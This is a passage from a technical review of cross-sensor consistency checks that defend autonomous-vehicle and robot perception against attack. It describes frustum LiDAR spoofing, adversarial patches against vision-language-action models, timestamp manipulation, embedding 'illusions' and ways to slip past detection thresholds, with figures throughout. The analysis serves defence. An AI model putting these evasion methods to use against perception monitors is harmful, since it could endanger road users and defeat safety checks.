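| Detecting cars (average precision) | Camera image | 14.3% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
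| | LiDAR depth | 1.6% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| | Stereo depth | 3.6% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| Recognising kitchen activities (accuracy) | Images | 0% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| | Motion | 0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| | Sound | 0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |

In a third task, models judged from text, sound and video whether a film review was positive or negative. Changing one word per sentence reduced the accuracy of ordinary fusion from 79.8% to 39.5%, while the odd-one-out model reached 66.1%. On clean data, the odd-one-out model had lower average precision for cars than ordinary fusion (90.6% against 93.5%) but slightly higher accuracy on the other two tasks.

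The network was better at finding the altered channel when the channels had more in common. It identified the altered channel 93.5% to 98.2% of the time on KITTI, but only 73.4% to 88.6% of the time on the kitchen videos. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean data on KITTI and about a third on the kitchen videos. Yang and colleagues explain that the KITTI channels contain much of the same information, while the sound, motion and images in a kitchen video often capture different things.

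The model's accuracy on clean data did not suffer despite a false-alarm rate of one in three, which would make most warning systems unusable. A false alarm here mainly reduces the weight given to one channel.

The researchers also tried comparing each channel's final results, such as bounding boxes and confidence scores, instead of the features. This worked less well on all three tasks. For altered motion data in the kitchen videos, the detection rate fell from 88.6% to 41.3%. A check that compares only final detections may therefore discard useful evidence.

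The attacks were adaptive, since they used full knowledge of the improved model. But each optimisation ran for only ten steps, and on KITTI it could change a pixel by at most 16/256 of the full range. The model had also trained on attacks of this kind, so an attack with more steps or a larger pixel change might work better.

The researchers made all the changes digitally and altered the image and the stereo depth map separately, although both come from cameras. This made the KITTI channels seem more independent than they are. A laser aimed at a real camera could change both, and the unaltered LiDAR might then appear to be the faulty one because it disagrees with the other two.

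### Checking where a robot model locates its own arm

A robot arm has sensors that measure the angles of its joints, which give it a sense of its own position called proprioception. These measurements do not depend on the camera, so a misleading image cannot change them.

Wang, Xu and Li (2026) use these sensors in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Attackers can optimise a patch on a public version of such a model, then use the patch against private versions trained for other tasks. Wang and colleagues found that these patches disrupt how the model perceives the robot itself. Some create features like those of a second arm, while others suppress the features of the real one.

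Their check, Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency (VPC), compares two estimates of where the arm appears in the image:

1. VPC calculates the 3D position of the wrist, palm and gripper from the joint readings and the manufacturer's description of the robot's shape.
2. It uses the camera's calibration to project these parts onto the image and marks the small image squares that should contain them.
3. It reads the features that the robot model's own vision network has calculated for each square and compares them with typical robot and background features.
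4. It measures how far the squares that look like the robot are from the region marked in step 2.

For step 3, the researchers recorded the mean and normal variation of robot and background features in clean images. The score for square k is

Rₖ = D_B(k) − D_R(k)

where D_B and D_R measure how far its features are from typical background and robot features. A high score means that the square looks more like the robot. VPC then converts the scores into weights πₖ that add up to 1, and calculates the residual

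D = √(Σₖ πₖdₖ²)

where dₖ is the distance from square k to the nearest square that should contain the arm. If all the weight lies on the arm, D is zero. If a patch ten squares away attracts 30% of the weight, D is √(0.3 × 10²), or about 5.5 squares. Suppressing the arm's features can also raise D, because the weights still have to add up to 1 and some of them shift to other parts of the image.

If D exceeds the threshold, VPC finds the squares outside the expected arm region that contribute most to D. It stops the vision network from using them, one at a time, until D falls below the threshold or VPC reaches its limit on blocked squares. The robot can then continue its task.

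Wang and colleagues tested VPC on two models, OpenVLA and π₀, in LIBERO, a simulator for robot tasks. To choose the threshold without using any attacks, they added patches of random noise to clean images and allowed fewer than 5% false alarms. With this threshold, VPC detected 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π₀. The false-alarm rates on clean images were 1.7% and 0.9%, respectively.

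If a robot processed five images a second, a false-alarm rate of 1.7% would mean one false alarm about every 12 seconds, which would be too many if the robot stopped each time. But blocking a few image squares did little harm. OpenVLA completed 53% to 78% of its tasks without VPC and 55% to 79% with it, depending on the group of tasks.

The same response restored much of the performance lost to attacks. The patches reduced OpenVLA's success rate to between 0% and 10%, and VPC raised it to between 42% and 75%. On π₀, the most effective patch reduced the success rate to between 8% and 40%, and VPC raised it to between 82% and 97%.

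The researchers also inserted a realistic second robot arm into the images. Defences that checked only for unusual image features had trouble detecting it because the arm looked natural. The best of five such defences had an average AUROC of 0.78 on OpenVLA, compared with 0.97 for VPC. Joint readings helped because they showed which arm was real.

In a test, a real robot arm had to put a yellow toy duck in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack but in only 5 of 20 with a patch. With VPC added, the system detected the attack in all 20 trials, and the arm completed the task in 16. Because there were only 20 trials, the true miss rate could be as high as about 14%.

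Wang and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on OpenVLA. One was designed to preserve the arm's features while changing the robot's actions. The other included D in the optimisation, with a weight that set the priority given to avoiding detection. With a low weight, the patch still disrupted the robot but triggered the check. Raising the weight made the patch harder to detect, but it then did little more harm than random noise. These results are encouraging, but both attacks were variants of one patch method, and the researchers tested them on only one group of simulated tasks.

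The joint readings show where the arm is but not where the duck is. A patch that made the model misplace the duck while leaving the arm's features intact could pass the check, and the researchers acknowledge that VPC does not cover such attacks. VPC also assumes that the joint sensors are trustworthy and the camera is correctly calibrated. In simulation, turning the camera by 5 degrees raised the score enough to give an AUROC of about 0.95, so bumping the camera could also trigger an alarm.

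### Digital changes, physical changes and injected signals

These designs have strong results, but mostly against adversarial examples:

| Design | Digital tests | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|
| VAuth | Rebuilt and garbled speech | White noise aimed at the accelerometer |
| Lip synchronisation | Noise added to sound and video | None |
| PhySense | Altered driving data and simulated attacks | Patches, screens and projected light |
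| Odd-one-out training | Altered images, depth maps, sound, motion data and text | None |
| VPC | Patches and a second arm in a simulator | A patch in view of a real arm |

The white noise in the VAuth study is the only clear case of a signal sent into a sensor to produce a false reading. The researchers measured only whether the accelerometer responded to the noise and did not carry out a complete attack. The patches and projections in the PhySense and VPC tests changed the scene, which the camera recorded correctly. None of these experiments used an ultrasonic command or a real laser to create false LiDAR points.

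Digital tests can overstate an attacker's abilities. The tests on KITTI let the attacker change each pixel separately, which would be very hard to do with light or sound. A real signal is usually less precise and might leave a more obvious conflict between sensors.

They can also understate the threat, because most of them limit the size of each change. A laser attack can remove a pedestrian from a point cloud or add thousands of points, far more than a 6% change in each depth value. A network trained to recognise small, optimised changes may miss these larger ones. VAuth and VPC depend less on such training, because they compare the suspect channel with a measurement of the speaker's body or the robot's joints.

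## Attacks that leave the sensors in agreement

A cross-modal check can detect a false reading only if another sensor contradicts it. An attacker can avoid a contradiction by changing something that the other sensors measure poorly, or by deceiving several sensors in the same way. Consistency checks therefore depend on two assumptions, first that the attacker controls only some sensors, and second that the others measure enough of the same thing. The second assumption is easier to break, because the attacker has to deceive only one sensor.

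### One direction, many distances

A single camera measures direction well and distance poorly. If its focal length is 700 pixels, one pixel corresponds to about 3 cm sideways at a distance of 20 m. To estimate a car's distance, the software needs the car's actual size. A car 1.5 m high at 20 m and a van 2 m high at about 27 m are both 52.5 pixels high in the image.

A camera box therefore fits objects at many distances, and a LiDAR object anywhere in the box's viewing cone lies in the right direction.

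Suppose a real car is 20 m ahead, and false points make the LiDAR detector report a car of the same size at 15 m on the same line of sight. The size of an object in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so the false car's box is 20/15, or 1.33, times as wide and as high as the real one's. The smaller box lies inside the larger one, and their overlap is the ratio of their areas:

IoU = (15/20)² ≈ 0.56

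With a threshold of 0.5, the system treats the two boxes as the same car, although the LiDAR distance is wrong by 5 m. If the real car is at distance d and the threshold is T, a false car passes the check at any distance between d√T and d/√T. For a car at 20 m and a threshold of 0.5, the range is 14.1 to 28.3 m. For a car at 40 m, it is twice as wide.

Raising the threshold to 0.7 would narrow the range for the nearer car to between 16.7 and 23.9 m. But detectors never draw their boxes perfectly, so a stricter threshold would also reject more real cars.

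The formula assumes that the two boxes have the same centre. If both cars stand on the road and the camera is 2 m above it, the nearer car appears lower in the image, and the overlap in the example falls to about 0.47. The attacker could raise the overlap back to 0.56 by placing the false car at 16 m.

### The frustum attack

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the frustum attack, which exploits this ambiguity. The attacker injects LiDAR points in front of or behind a real car, within the camera's viewing cone for that car, and does not tamper with the camera. The attacker must know roughly where the car is but needs no knowledge of the perception model.

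The researchers first confirmed that fusion protects against simpler attacks. When they placed a false car without regard to the camera image, the success rate was generally below 5% on three of four fusion models. The fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

They then tested the frustum attack on eight perception systems. PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR use only LiDAR data, while Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet, AVOD, EPNet and Baidu's Apollo combine it with camera images. They tested Apollo in a simulator and the other seven on the KITTI dataset. For each real car in the KITTI scenes, they simulated between 2 and 200 false points at positions from 10 m in front of the car to 30 m behind it. This produced more than 75 million attacks.

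With every model tested, at least one of these combinations created a false car for nearly every car between 15 and 40 m away. The minimum number of points averaged below 20 for nearly all the models. A random cluster of points worked about as well as one that traced the outline of a car, which makes the attack more practical because a real laser does not place points perfectly.

These results overstate how often a single attempt would succeed. They count a car as vulnerable if any combination of number of points and distance worked, but an attacker on the road would have to choose one combination in advance.

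The attack can also make a real car disappear from the model's output. Frustum PointNet uses the camera to find a car, then searches for a single object among the LiDAR points in that car's viewing cone. In one example, the real car was 25 m away and had 238 LiDAR points. Twenty random false points about 7 m behind it were enough to make the model report a car at the false position and none at the real one. The camera and LiDAR still both indicated a car in that direction. At 35 m, suitably chosen false points could hide half of the cars from every model except EPNet.

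### How it evaded the defences

Hallyburton and colleagues also ran the attack against three defences that look for physically impossible point clouds. On the seven KITTI models, between 92% and 100% of the successful attacks still worked with CARLO in place. With SVF, tested on PointPillars, about 90% still worked. A real car blocks most of the beams that would otherwise pass through a false car behind it, so the false car does not show the empty space that CARLO looks for.

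Shadow-Catcher did somewhat better on the four fusion models, where 58% to 91% of the attacks still worked, but it also rejected at least 64% of the real objects. Hallyburton and colleagues built their own version of Shadow-Catcher because the original code was not public, and their version also performed worse than the original against ordinary attacks. They attribute this partly to the original tests using the true positions of objects instead of a detector's less accurate boxes.

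In all these tests, the false points were 5 to 16 m behind the real car. A false car in front of the real one, as in the 15 m example, should be easier for CARLO to detect, because the real car's remaining points would lie behind it. The tests therefore do not show that a frustum attack can evade these defences at every distance.

None of the three defences compares the LiDAR with a camera. Liu and Park's LIFE system does, but Hallyburton and colleagues did not run it. They argue that it would miss the attack because it matches camera and LiDAR boxes in the image, where the false car is in the right place, and compares depth at only a few points. Liu and Park acknowledge that LIFE cannot detect false objects behind or very near real ones. This is good evidence of a blind spot, but it does not show how often LIFE would miss the attack in practice.

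### What stereo, radar and tracking would add

Frustum attacks work because the camera provides little information about distance, so an independent distance measurement is the obvious remedy. The stereo cameras described earlier record a shift of 18.9 pixels for a car at 20 m and 25.2 pixels for one at 15 m. They could easily detect this difference, but a 5 m difference would be hard to detect for cars much farther away.

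A false car behind a real one is harder to check because the real car hides everything behind it from the cameras, which measure only the distance to the real car. The system would have to compare each LiDAR point with the camera depth in the same direction and detect points that lie beyond a solid surface. But beams from a LiDAR on the roof can pass over a low car that blocks the cameras' view, so some points behind it may be genuine.

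Radar would record an echo from the real car at 20 m but none from a false car at 15 m. The missing echo is weaker evidence than a conflicting distance would be, because radar also misses some real objects. If the false car is behind the real one, the missing echo is even weaker evidence, since the real car may block the radar too. But if the fusion model no longer reports the real car, the car's radar echo contradicts the model's output. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test radar.

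Tracking forces the attacker to keep the false object consistent over time. The researchers connected Frustum PointNet to a Kalman filter that received five detections a second and rejected outliers. In one test, they injected ten clusters of points over two seconds, each closer than the one before, behind a car waiting at an intersection 35 m away. The filter accepted eight of the resulting detections and predicted a collision about one second later.

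In another test, the vehicle was following a car on a motorway at the same speed. Five clusters over one second, each slightly farther away than the last, made the car ahead seem to accelerate. Adaptive cruise control would normally respond by speeding up, although the test did not include this step. Radar would be particularly useful here because it measures speed directly and would show that the distance to the car was not changing.

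The Apollo test extended to the vehicle's controls. When the researchers added false points in front of a real car in recorded simulator data, Apollo detected a new obstacle and braked to a stop in its lane. The simulator could not change LiDAR data while running, so they calculated Apollo's commands separately and replayed them.

### From simulation to a real laser

Hallyburton and colleagues also placed a laser behind a real car and aimed it over the roof at a VLP-16 LiDAR. Because the laser, car and LiDAR were in line, the researchers could move a cluster of false points nearer or farther along that line by changing the delay of the laser pulses, without re-aiming the laser.

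This line-up occurs naturally in traffic, for example when the attacker drives in the same lane as the other two vehicles. But the laser and the LiDAR were stationary in the experiments, even when the car between them moved. Sato and colleagues have since aimed a laser at a LiDAR on a car travelling at 60 km/h, which makes the attack more plausible on the road. Timing randomisation on newer LiDARs would still be an obstacle.

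The newer Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack by You and colleagues has a similar name but aims to hide objects. It disturbs the most important one-degree slices of the LiDAR's view, called frustums. Disturbing 20 slices hid 96.6% of nearby cars in nuScenes, compared with 73% to 78% for two earlier methods that did not choose the most important slices. In KITTI, disturbing three slices hid 97% of pedestrians.

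A camera would still show the car or pedestrian, so this attack leaves the sensors in disagreement. All the tests were digital and used detectors without a camera. The attack is relevant because it reduces the amount of LiDAR data an attacker has to control, which could make it easier to combine with an attack on the camera. It also makes the camera more important for defence. An earlier check that looks for LiDAR shadows without a matching object raised false alarms in 61% of 7,481 attack-free scenes when You and colleagues rebuilt it.

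### One object that deceives several sensors

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a single 3D-printed object with a shape that both the camera and LiDAR detectors fail to recognise. The object is an adversarial example, so the attack doesn't inject a signal. Cao, Wang and colleagues point out that attacking the two sensors separately, by putting a sticker on an object and aiming a laser at the LiDAR, would require two kinds of equipment and precise synchronisation.

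Changing an object's shape affects both its appearance in the image and the positions of its LiDAR points. The researchers started with a computer model of an ordinary object such as a traffic cone and simulated what the camera and LiDAR would record. They used the simulation to calculate how moving each part of the surface would change the detectors' output, then adjusted the shape step by step until the fusion system no longer detected the object. The finished cone looked slightly worn or broken.

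The attacks assumed full knowledge of the fusion system and were tested with three types of object, in 100 KITTI scenes each. More than 91% succeeded against the fusion software from Apollo and Autoware. Objects optimised for one fusion system also fooled others about 75% of the time, so an attacker might not need full knowledge of the target. In a simulator, a car controlled by Apollo hit an altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

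The physical results are more limited. A LiDAR on a real vehicle failed to detect the printed object in 107 of 108 frames, but this test did not include the camera. In a miniature road scene, both sensors' detectors missed the object at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions.

A check that compares detected objects would find no conflict, since neither detector reports anything. Comparing distances would not help either, because the camera and LiDAR data both contain a real cone at its true distance. But a simpler program that looks for anything standing above the road surface could still find the cone in that data without recognising it.

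A radar might also detect the object and trigger emergency braking. Cao and colleagues consider this protection incomplete, citing a study in which automatic braking systems failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time. According to Khan and colleagues, Zhu and others showed in 2024 that adversarial objects can interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time and get past redundancy checks. Adding another type of sensor therefore helps only if the same object does not fool it too.

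### Interference through a shared power supply

Sensors in one device often share a power source. An attacker can send an electrical signal along the power cable or ground wire, and the signal may reach all of them. Xiao and colleagues conclude that redundant sensors are ineffective against this kind of interference. Because cables carry the signal well, some of these attacks have worked from more than 10 m away.

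Whether a consistency check would notice depends on how similarly the sensors respond. Suppose two identical sensors share the reference voltage against which their converters measure. If interference lowers this voltage by 5%, both readings rise by about 5%, and the sensors still agree. If the interference adds an error of g₁a to one reading and g₂a to the other, where a is the strength of the interference and g₁ and g₂ describe how strongly each sensor responds, the residual changes by

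(g₁ − g₂)a

Identical sensors have nearly equal values of g, so even a large error may leave almost no residual.

A camera and a LiDAR would be much harder to deceive this way. The same electrical signal might brighten part of an image and shift or remove LiDAR points, but it would be unlikely to create a pedestrian at the same position in both. A cross-modal check could raise an alarm if the two disagreed, although the system might have no trustworthy sensor left. The claim that redundancy is ineffective is a general judgement from a survey, which does not report a test of a consistency check under such interference.

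The attacker has to know which frequencies affect the target, and these often differ between sensors. The attacker also needs access to the wiring, for example through a charging cable or a shared power socket, and a moving car is normally connected to neither. Designers can reduce the risk by giving the sensors separate power supplies or by using voltage regulators that suppress the interference better.

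### Cross-Modal Phantom

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes an attack that uses two signals to create the same false object in a camera and a LiDAR. An infrared projector would produce an image of a car or pedestrian for the camera, and a laser or radio transmitter would inject matching LiDAR points. The attacker would choose a position on the road and use the sensors' calibration to calculate where an object there should appear in the image.

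The researchers simulated the effects of this equipment, which they did not build, by editing 400 KITTI scenes. They added a false car to 200 scenes and a false pedestrian to the other 200, each time placing an image patch and a cluster of LiDAR points at the same position, between 20 and 40 m ahead. They counted an attack as successful if the model detected the intended kind of object there with a confidence score above 0.5.

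The model detected 176 of the false cars (88%) and 166 of the false pedestrians (83%), or 85.5% overall. The average confidence score for successful attacks was 0.75 for cars and 0.56 for pedestrians. Khan and Hasan conclude that false agreement between sensors can compromise fusion.

The experiment does not establish this, because the false images may have contributed nothing to the 85.5%. The model was based on PointPillars, whose published version takes only LiDAR points. Khan and Hasan describe a fusion system that attaches image features to each point before PointPillars processes it, but they report no test with the LiDAR points alone. In 2020, Sun and colleagues had already fooled PointPillars more than 80% of the time with over 60 false points and no change to the camera image.

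A more informative experiment would compare four versions of each scene: one with only the false points, one with only the image patch, one with both in the same place and one with both in different places. If the attack succeeded much more often with both in the same place than with the points alone, the camera data would have affected the result.

Khan and Hasan also did not test a consistency check. A simple one would fail if the attack worked as intended, because the LiDAR and camera boxes would overlap as they do for a real pedestrian. A third sensor or a check on the object's movement over time might still reveal the attack.

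### Coordinating two signals on the road

Requiring two signals does not by itself make an attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose each signal works in 90% of frames, independently of the other, and the vehicle starts tracking an object after eight detections in ten frames. An attacker who needs only one signal would succeed about 93% of the time. If the attacker needs two, both would work in 81% of frames, and the success rate would fall to about 71%.

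Matching the signals is probably the bigger problem. A pedestrian 0.6 m wide and 30 m away is only 14 pixels wide in the earlier example's camera image. An aiming error of half a degree would shift the image by about 6 pixels and reduce its overlap with the LiDAR box to 0.39, even with no other errors. Khan and Hasan note that the two signals must also arrive within the same fusion cycle. The LiDAR used for KITTI takes about 100 ms per scan, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 m, so the attacker would have to keep adjusting both signals.

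Projecting the image onto the road, as Khan and Hasan suggest, is also difficult because the image would have to be stretched. If the camera is 2 m above the road and the false car is 1.5 m high and 30 m away, a line from the camera past the top of the false car reaches the road 120 m away. The image would therefore have to extend from 30 to 120 m, and a small change in the camera's position would distort it. Shining the light directly into the camera would avoid this, but the attacker would then have to hit a small moving lens as well as the LiDAR.

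None of these studies deceived the camera and LiDAR of a moving vehicle with two coordinated signals. The closest physical result is a miniature test by Cao and colleagues, which used one object and no injected signal. The need to coordinate two signals therefore still makes it hard to create a false object on an empty road, but it does not prevent a frustum attack, which needs only one laser and a real car in the right place.

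## Honest disagreement, timing errors and the response to an alarm

A consistency check can fail even when an attacker controls only one sensor and another contradicts it. If the sensors often disagree without an attack, real alarms are hard to tell from false ones. The comparison can also be invalid, for instance if the system pairs a camera image with a LiDAR scan from a different moment.

### Why sensors disagree without an attack

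Ordinary driving produces many conflicts between sensors that work correctly:

| Cause | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|
| Darkness | The camera misses a pedestrian, but the LiDAR supplies its own light and records one |
| Heavy rain or fog | The LiDAR loses a distant car that the radar still detects |
| Glass, wet roads and glossy paint | The LiDAR records nothing, or a point behind the surface |
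| Occlusion | A LiDAR on the roof records an object that a parked car hides from a lower sensor |
| Calibration drift | A knock turns the camera slightly, so every object shifts in the image |
| Different sampling rates | Two sensors record a moving object at different moments |

The reflective surfaces in the table cause the same errors as the mirrors that Yahia and colleagues placed on purpose.

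Small calibration errors matter most for narrow or distant objects. If the camera turns by half a degree, its box for a real pedestrian 30 m away no longer matches the LiDAR box. The aiming error described earlier had the same effect on a projected pedestrian.

Timing differences can also make accurate sensors disagree. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) reports that cameras typically take 30 to 60 images a second, while LiDARs make 10 to 20 scans. Many images therefore have no scan from exactly the same moment, so the software accepts the nearest one within a tolerance, which was 0.1 seconds in the paper's test system. Someone running across the road at 3 m/s moves 30 cm in that time, about half the width of their body. The camera and LiDAR boxes then have an IoU of about 0.33, although both sensors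 are right.

The false-alarm rates of the cross-modal checks described earlier ranged from about 1% for VPC, the check on robot arms, to about a third for the odd-one-out network on kitchen videos. The KITTI driving dataset contains only daytime driving in good weather, so a false-alarm rate measured on it may be far lower than the rate on a wet night.

### From error rates to alarms per hour

At ten comparisons a second, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, lower than any of those above, would produce 36 false alarms an hour.

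The system could wait for several flagged comparisons in a row before it raises an alarm. If each comparison has a probability p of a false flag, independently of the others, then n particular comparisons in a row all have false flags with probability pⁿ. The cost is a slower response to real attacks. The table assumes p = 0.1% and an attack that the check flags in half of all comparisons:

| Flags required in a row | False alarms | Average time to detect the attack | Distance travelled at 60 km/h |
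|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 an hour | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| 2 | One in 28 hours | 0.6 s | 10 m |
| 3 | One in about 3 years of non-stop driving | 1.4 s | 23 m |

If the check flags an obvious attack 90% of the time, a rule that requires three flags in a row still raises the alarm in only about 0.4 seconds. But an attacker who knows the rule can leave out every third false reading, so the count never reaches three. The cumulative-sum test is harder to evade this way because one normal reading may not return its score to zero.

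The false alarm figures assume that errors are independent, but many of the causes above last for seconds or longer. A wet patch of road or a shop window affects many comparisons in a row. Suppose the overall rate is still 0.1%, but each false flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next comparison. The 36 false flags an hour then arrive in about 3.6 groups of ten on average. Since 81% of the groups contain at least three flags, the system raises about 2.9 false alarms an hour instead of one every three years.

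Requiring sensors to disagree repeatedly before raising an alarm will not filter out a permanent fault, such as a camera that has turned on its mount, however many repetitions are required. Designers therefore need to measure how long false flags last on real drives as well as how often they occur.

### Attacks on timing

An attacker can also create a false pairing without changing any sensor data. The fusion software pairs an image with a scan if

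|t_C − t_L| ≤ tolerance

where t_C and t_L are the times written on the camera and LiDAR data. It does not examine whether the contents match. If the true recording times are u_C and u_L, an attacker wants |u_C − u_L| to be large while the written times stay close together.

Shahriar and colleagues call their attack DejaVu and describe three ways to carry it out:

- sending false time signals to the vehicle's clocks, because the usual synchronisation protocol has no built-in authentication
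- taking over a sensor's computer and changing the times it writes
- impersonating a LiDAR on the vehicle's internal network and resending old scans with new times.

This is tampering with digital data, so it falls outside signal injection. It is relevant because it targets the comparison meant to detect injected signals.

The researchers delayed one or both sensors in recorded drives. They tested MVXNet, a fusion model, on KITTI and the newer BEVFusion on nuScenes. The scores below are average precision, from 0 to 100.

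| Model | Object | No delay | LiDAR one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet | Cars | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet | Pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| MVXNet | Cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion | Cars | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion | Pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 |

A delay of about 0.1 seconds caused an 88.5% drop for cars on MVXNet. This figure is not the share of cars that went undetected, because KITTI's usual rule counts a car as detected only if the predicted and true boxes have an IoU of at least 0.7. A car at 30 km/h covers 0.8 m in 0.1 seconds, and a box 4 m long that is displaced by 0.8 m has an IoU of about 0.67. Some of the "missed" cars were therefore probably detected slightly too far away. This may also explain why the drop was smaller for pedestrians, since KITTI's threshold for them is lower.

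Delaying the camera hardly affected MVXNet and lowered BEVFusion's score for cars by only 7.4%. A model that tracks cars from frame to frame depended more on the camera, and a three-frame camera delay cut its tracking accuracy by 73%.

When the researchers delayed both sensors by one frame, BEVFusion's score for cars fell to 9.6. The image and the scan matched because they came from the same moment, but both were out of date, so a check that compares only those two sensors would not detect the delay.

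The team also replayed old LiDAR scans to Autoware in a driving simulator. In one run, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. They did not test a physical vehicle, and a real attacker would need access to the car's internal network and a good knowledge of its design.

Cryptography is more useful here than against sound or laser light. Signed timestamps and sequence numbers can stop an outsider from forging or resending messages, and a vehicle can compare several independent clocks. If an attacker controls a sensor's own computer, however, these measures do not stop that computer from signing a false time.

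### AION: checking time from the content

If a system cannot trust the timestamps, it can examine whether the camera and LiDAR data seem to show the same moment. The group behind DejaVu built a detector for this, called AION, which they describe in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026). It works in four steps:

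1. A small neural network converts the features of each image and each scan into a list of 256 numbers. Both kinds of data use the same format, called a shared representation, so that AION can compare them directly.
2. AION calculates the similarity between each of the last few images and each of the last few scans. This produces a square table, with the pairs that should match on its diagonal.
3. Dynamic time warping, a standard method for aligning sequences that run at different speeds, finds the path through the table with the highest total similarity.
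4. AION raises an alarm if this total is too low.

When three images and three LiDAR scans are synchronised, each match on the diagonal scores nearly 1 and the total is close to 3. If the LiDAR lags and the best three matches score only 0.6 each, the total is 1.8.

Consecutive frames of a drive look almost the same, which makes small delays hard to detect. During training, AION therefore penalises similarity between an image from time i and a scan from a different time j by

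λ · max(0, S)², with λ = tanh(|i − j| / s)

where S is their similarity and s controls how quickly the weight λ rises. If s is 5, the weight is about 0.2 for neighbouring frames and 0.96 for frames ten steps apart. A separate penalty, (S − 1)², pulls images and scans from the same moment together.

Shahriar and colleagues tested seven kinds of timing fault, including random delays, gradual drift and frozen frames, on KITTI and nuScenes. The average AUROC was about 0.95 when the attack changed the timing of only the camera or only the LiDAR, and they report an average of 0.92 "on most attacks" when it changed both.

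That average leaves out two of the seven joint attacks. When both sensors froze on the same moment, the AUROC was 0.13 on KITTI and 0.10 on nuScenes. When both played their frames in reverse, it was 0.52 and 0.51, no better than chance. The average over all seven is about 0.75.

A score near 0.1 means that AION usually rated frozen data as more consistent than normal driving, because a frozen image still matches a frozen scan, and both match the earlier images and scans. Reversing the score would not solve the problem, since a car waiting at a red light produces the same pattern. The researchers suggest adding motion sensors or data from the vehicle's controls. The system could then detect a problem when the wheels are turning but the camera and LiDAR both show a motionless scene.

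Even an AUROC of 0.95 may not be enough for a check that runs constantly. Suppose the scores for clean and attacked data follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1% would then catch half of the attacked samples, and one with a rate of 0.1% would catch only about 22%. AION's real scores may be distributed differently, but the AUROC alone does not rule out detection rates this low. Speed is less of a concern, because AION took about 3.3 milliseconds per check on an older graphics card and a perception system normally has 50 to 100 milliseconds for each frame.

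### Misleading a learned measure of agreement

In AION's tests, the attacker changes the timing but leaves the images and scans intact. An attacker who can alter the data might target the shared representation. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) demonstrated such an attack on larger networks of the same general kind in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*.

These networks, such as ImageBind and AudioCLIP, convert images, sounds and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. A photograph of a dog and a recording of barking should have similar embeddings. The attacker starts with an input x, such as an image, and chooses a target y of another kind, such as a sentence. An optimiser then looks for a change δ, too small for people to notice, that minimises

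1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(y))

where E converts each input into its embedding and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The altered image looks the same to a person, but the network treats it as a match for the sentence.

Genuine pairs are only moderately close in these networks, and Zhang and colleagues found that an optimised pair can be much closer than any natural one. A check that raises an alarm when similarity is too low would therefore pass the fake as an unusually good match. An upper limit on similarity would offer little protection, because the attacker could stop optimising once the score was in the normal range.

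The attack misled classification based on ImageBind and AudioCLIP more than 99% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the network. When the attacker knew less, images optimised on OpenCLIP, a publicly available network, still succeeded against ImageBind in 100% of cases and against AudioCLIP in 90%. The attack also fooled Amazon's Titan, a commercial product whose inner workings are secret, on 42% of the examples.

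Compressing the image as a JPEG can remove some of the changes, but the researchers adapted the attack to survive compression, and it succeeded in 88% of cases in one test and 94% in another. They also evaded a detector that modifies the image slightly and checks whether the results are inconsistent.

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) presented a later defence that regenerates the image before the network processes it. An image-generating model produces ten slightly different clean versions of each input, and the defence takes a majority vote on the results. They tested this on a system that generates a new picture from an ImageBind embedding. Without the defence, a classifier ranked the attacker's chosen label first for 62% of the pictures and among its top five for 90%. With the defence, these figures fell to 0% and 2%. However, the test images came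 from the earlier study, so they were not optimised against this defence.

All these attacks changed digital files, and neither study tested a consistency check on a vehicle. Changing a real camera image so precisely with light would be much harder. Still, the results show that high similarity in a learned representation does not prove that two inputs show the same thing.

### Choosing a response

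Once a check raises an alarm, the system has to decide which data to use. A conflict between two channels doesn't reveal which one is false, and a timing alarm complicates the choice because both may be accurate. If the LiDAR scan is only old, discarding it removes data from the sensor the detector relies on most. Pairing the scan with the right image or correcting for the delay would be better. Shahriar and colleagues suggest fusion software that does this and also calculates how much confidence the result deserves.

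The recommended responses to low confidence are to slow down, leave more space to other vehicles or reduce the level of automation. Slowing down helps because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. With a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car needs about 23 m to stop from 60 km/h but only 10 m from 40 km/h, so a sensor with a shorter range may be good enough at the lower speed.

A full stop removes more of the risk from a missed obstacle, but it can cause a collision on a motorway. The right response therefore depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. A voice assistant can ask its owner to confirm a payment, which takes a few seconds, but a drone that switched off its motors in the air would fall.

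Most alarms will probably be false. If a car encountered an attack once in 10,000 hours of driving, a check with one false alarm every 28 hours would raise about 360 false alarms for every real attack. The response to an alarm therefore has to be safe when nothing is wrong.

Some attackers want to trigger the alarm, just as some use false obstacles to make a car brake. If a car stopped whenever its sensors disagreed, an attacker could stop it with any crude interference with one sensor, without having to fake a convincing obstacle. The radio waves that shut down LiDARs in the PhantomLiDAR experiments probably also exploited a safety response.

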